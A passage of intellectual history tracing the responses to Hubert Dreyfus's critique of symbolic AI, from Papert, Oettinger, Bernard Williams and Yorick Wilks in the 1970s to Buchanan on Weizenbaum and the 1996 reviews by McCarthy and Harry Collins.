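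Finally, Papert complained that Dreyfus never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Papert thought that intelligence came from having a great deal of knowledge, so an intelligent program would have to be large, and that the field mainly lacked money and talented people. He was right that size would matter. But he dismissed as romantics those who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. Today's systems are artificial neural networks that learn from data, and they are closer to what the romantics had in mind than to anything Papert proposed.

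### Oettinger's preface

Dreyfus seems to have got some help from his critics. The acknowledgments in his 1972 book name Papert among the readers without whose help it would have been "easier to dismiss". Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist, wrote the preface. He had earlier called Dreyfus's analysis "penetrating", which bewildered Papert. Oettinger thought AI researchers had "simply shouted loud" at the earlier papers. He asked them to welcome Dreyfus, use what he had got right, and correct his mistakes in public, "gently but ever so firmly".

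Oettinger didn't correct any mistakes himself, but he noted that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers, when progress on hard problems might normally be slow. He also thought that new evidence from AI, psychology or neurophysiology might some day settle the dispute. This treats the dispute as largely a question of fact, which fits Dreyfus's survey of research better than it fits his regress arguments.

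Buchanan's abstract makes no charge of incompetence or bad faith, and its tone is closer to what Oettinger asked for than to Papert's memo. Feigenbaum, Buchanan's colleague on DENDRAL, was ruder. Recto recalls in a blog post on the book that Feigenbaum called this sort of thing "cotton candy". Even Papert conceded that students of robotics might benefit from reading Merleau-Ponty, who had shown what was wrong with crude theories of behaviour, but he didn't think this had any bearing on whether someone could build a robot.

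### The exchange in *The New York Review of Books*

The most searching reply came from Bernard Williams, a Cambridge philosopher who worked outside AI. His review of the book, "How Smart Are Computers?", appeared in The New York Review of Books on 15 November 1973.

Williams asked what sort of thing Dreyfus's special human abilities were. Dreyfus treated telling the essential from the inessential as a method that people use to solve hard problems and machines lack. Williams pointed out that this is already part of solving a hard problem, so to say that machines can't do it is just to say that they can't solve the problem, without giving a reason. Another ability, "zeroing in" on a promising line, may refer to an experience in which the parts of a problem seem to fall into place. Perhaps no machine could have that experience, but Dreyfus hadn't shown that a machine would need it. Williams's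 argument improves on the objection that programs needn't work as people do, because it explains that Dreyfus's list of abilities looked so convincing because it mixed descriptions of the task with descriptions of what the task feels like.

Williams also doubted Dreyfus's argument from the regress of rules. Dreyfus held that the regress ends in certain facts of human life, the ways people just do go on. Williams agreed that such facts exist but saw no reason to think they were impossible to explain. If someone did explain them, a programmer might be able to put a good enough version of them into a machine. He also asked about simpler animals. Dreyfus relied heavily on how everything in a human culture is connected, which is no obstacle to simulating a creature with very little culture.

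Eight days later Yorick Wilks drafted a letter to the magazine under the heading of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (1973). *Yorick Wilks* (Mori, 2019) describes him as a British computer scientist who has contributed to fields including philosophy and machine translation. Wilks thought AI researchers should be grateful to Williams, since they seemed "unable or unwilling to defend themselves".

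Most of the letter, though, criticizes Williams for relying on the distinction between performance programs and cognitive simulation. Wilks called the distinction almost empty, because nobody knew how brains solve problems, only how people say they solve them. He compared the difficulty to working out what language a computer was using from only the contents of its registers, the small stores that hold the numbers it is working on. That would be nearly impossible even for someone who knew all the candidate languages, and nobody has a list of candidates for the brain. Wilks was right that researchers couldn't confirm that a program thinks as people do, but they can sometimes rule it out without knowing how the brain works. For example, a program that examines thousands of chess positions for every move is not playing as Dreyfus did.

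Wilks was more careful than Williams about analogue devices. Dreyfus allowed that such a device might reproduce human abilities, and Williams answered that a digital machine can model any analogue theory that is precise enough. Wilks warned that a proof of this kind covers only the class of devices it defines. He thought it was still an open question whether digital methods could approximate the motions of three bodies that attract one another by gravity. If they couldn't, three such bodies would be a device that no digital computer could simulate, although Wilks admitted it was hard to see how anyone would use it to imitate a person.

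Wilks's letter probably never appeared. The exchange that The New York Review of Books printed on 27 June 1974 contains letters from Dreyfus and John Haugeland and a reply from Williams.

Dreyfus cited a report on AI by Sir James Lighthill in support. Lighthill, an applied mathematician, wrote it to help Britain's Science Research Council decide which AI projects to fund. He found programs for narrow, specialised problems somewhat encouraging but thought general-purpose ones were as remote as ever. He blamed many of the failures on the combinatorial explosion, the way possibilities multiply as a problem grows.

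Dreyfus says that Lighthill recommended ending all British funding for AI. That is probably an exaggeration, since McCarthy writes in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill approved in principle of work on advanced automation. McCarthy thought Lighthill's report misunderstood the field. He wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic was by definition a device for reducing it. Lighthill was also disappointed that programs for tasks such as interpreting mass spectra, which DENDRAL did, needed so much specialist knowledge from their programmers. McCarthy replied that much of AI research consisted of finding out how to represent such knowledge.

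McCarthy criticized his fellow AI researchers nearly as harshly. He complained about papers that announced a computer had done something new without explaining how, and he regretted that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions that failed. Dreyfus had been making much the same criticisms since 1965.

Dreyfus saw that Lighthill's report was not enough, because Lighthill argued mainly from past disappointments, and a defender of AI could always answer that better heuristics were coming. So Dreyfus added that programs such as SHRDLU succeeded only because their domains were so restricted, an explanation he would develop in his 1979 introduction. His new example of failure was Eugene Charniak's attempt at MIT to write a program that understood a single episode of a children's story. Dreyfus said this had so far proved impossible because even a children's story involves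 owning, giving and wanting. Charniak's attempt is better evidence than the old failures in translation, since he deliberately chose a small piece of everyday life, but it was only one attempt and still recent.

Dreyfus also protested that he had never claimed to prove intelligent machines impossible. Williams apologised for not making this clear, but said that most of Dreyfus's philosophical arguments were not the kind that could show anything relevant, whether or not he meant them as proofs. He added, correctly, that Dreyfus had again ignored the question about simpler animals. Haugeland had tried a different defence, suggesting that the brain might not divide into parts with separate functions, in which case a digital computer might be unable to simulate it. Williams thought it would be rash to rule this out. But as he noted, it would apply to most living things, so it doesn't support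 Dreyfus's claims about human culture in particular.

### Buchanan on Weizenbaum

In 1976 Buchanan reviewed another critic of AI, and this time he gave his reasons at length. They show how he dealt with a hostile book, though not what he had thought of Dreyfus's. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that it is immoral to give computers certain kinds of work. Buchanan boiled the book down to two premises and a conclusion:

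- It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
- Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore those parts of human experience that no language can describe.
- So it is wrong to use computers for tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan thought the first premise was harder to apply than Weizenbaum supposed. Voting, for instance, deliberately treats people as anonymous. He also complained that the book leaves readers to work out what the premises mean and whether they are true. He doesn't raise Papert's objection about the "superhuman human", which applies here too. No person fully understands another's problems, so the argument seems to rule out many human doctors and managers as well.

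Buchanan agreed with much of Weizenbaum's criticism, including that people find programs hard to understand. He called this "a great shortcoming" but said researchers had noticed it. He also suggested that the claims of ten and twenty years earlier should have been more cautious, promising only that computers would simulate some aspects of human thought and complement human problem solvers. He thought a program was less dangerous if it could show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions, and if its user was willing to overrule it. He preferred Wiener's advice to give people and computers the work that suits each, which is close to what Dreyfus had recommended in 1965.

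Buchanan rejected what he called the "anti-rationalism" of Weizenbaum's book. Weizenbaum had asked why anyone should have to explain the obligation to protect life from being treated as an object. Buchanan answered that scientists who want to stop a line of research, such as work on recombinant DNA, owe the public their reasons, because voters and legislators can't make an informed decision without them. Weizenbaum had said that he wasn't asking others to adopt his criteria, only to listen to their own consciences. Buchanan saw that this doesn't help much, since nobody can tell what another person's conscience has told him. He still recommended the book for discussion.

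### The reviews of the 1992 edition

By the 1980s the argument centred on common sense. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, accepted the Dreyfus brothers' history of AI as roughly correct and agreed that the problem of common-sense knowledge was unsolved, but said "you need more than that fact to prove it unsolvable". He pointed out that researchers had formulated the problem in the 1950s but had begun to formalise non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, only in the late 1970s. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety can fly, and will take it back on learning that Tweety is a penguin. McCarthy was right that failure to solve a problem doesn't prove it unsolvable, but thirty years without a solution is some evidence against a method.

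Relations had improved by winter 1988, when *Daedalus* published its issue *Artificial Intelligence* with both Dreyfus and McCarthy on the advisory board. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, described AI as back at a branching point between two approaches from the early 1950s, one using symbols to represent the world and the other using networks of simple units to imitate the brain. Symbolic AI soon lost its dominance, and Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* dates its collapse to around 1990. When MIT Press reissued Dreyfus's book in 1992, it wrote in its description of the new edition that symbolic AI was in decline and that more AI researchers were reading philosophy.

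In 1996 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed five reviews of this edition, including one by McCarthy, together with a response from Dreyfus. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Degenerating Program?* (Strom and Darden, 1996) takes its title from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who called a line of research degenerating when its supporters keep patching their theories without predicting anything new. Researchers were now discussing in one of their own journals whether symbolic AI could recover, whereas in 1972 Dreyfus had still been trying to persuade people that it was in trouble.

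The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Embedded or embodied?* (1996), accepted Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but found three faults in the theory behind them. First, Dreyfus examined culture and everyday life philosophically but not science and mathematics, so he drew too sharp a line between formal knowledge, which computers could have, and informal knowledge, which they couldn't. Second, he moved too easily from what is true of a group to what is true of each member. Human language may depend on people in general having bodies, but it doesn't follow that every speaker needs a complete one. Third, he overlooked how much computers can appear to do because their users make up for what they lack. MYCIN, for example, depended on the doctor using it.

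In *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, Collins later counted Dreyfus and Weizenbaum among AI's productive critics. In the 1996 review, he wanted researchers to find out why computers succeed where they do and whether a machine could ever be socialised.
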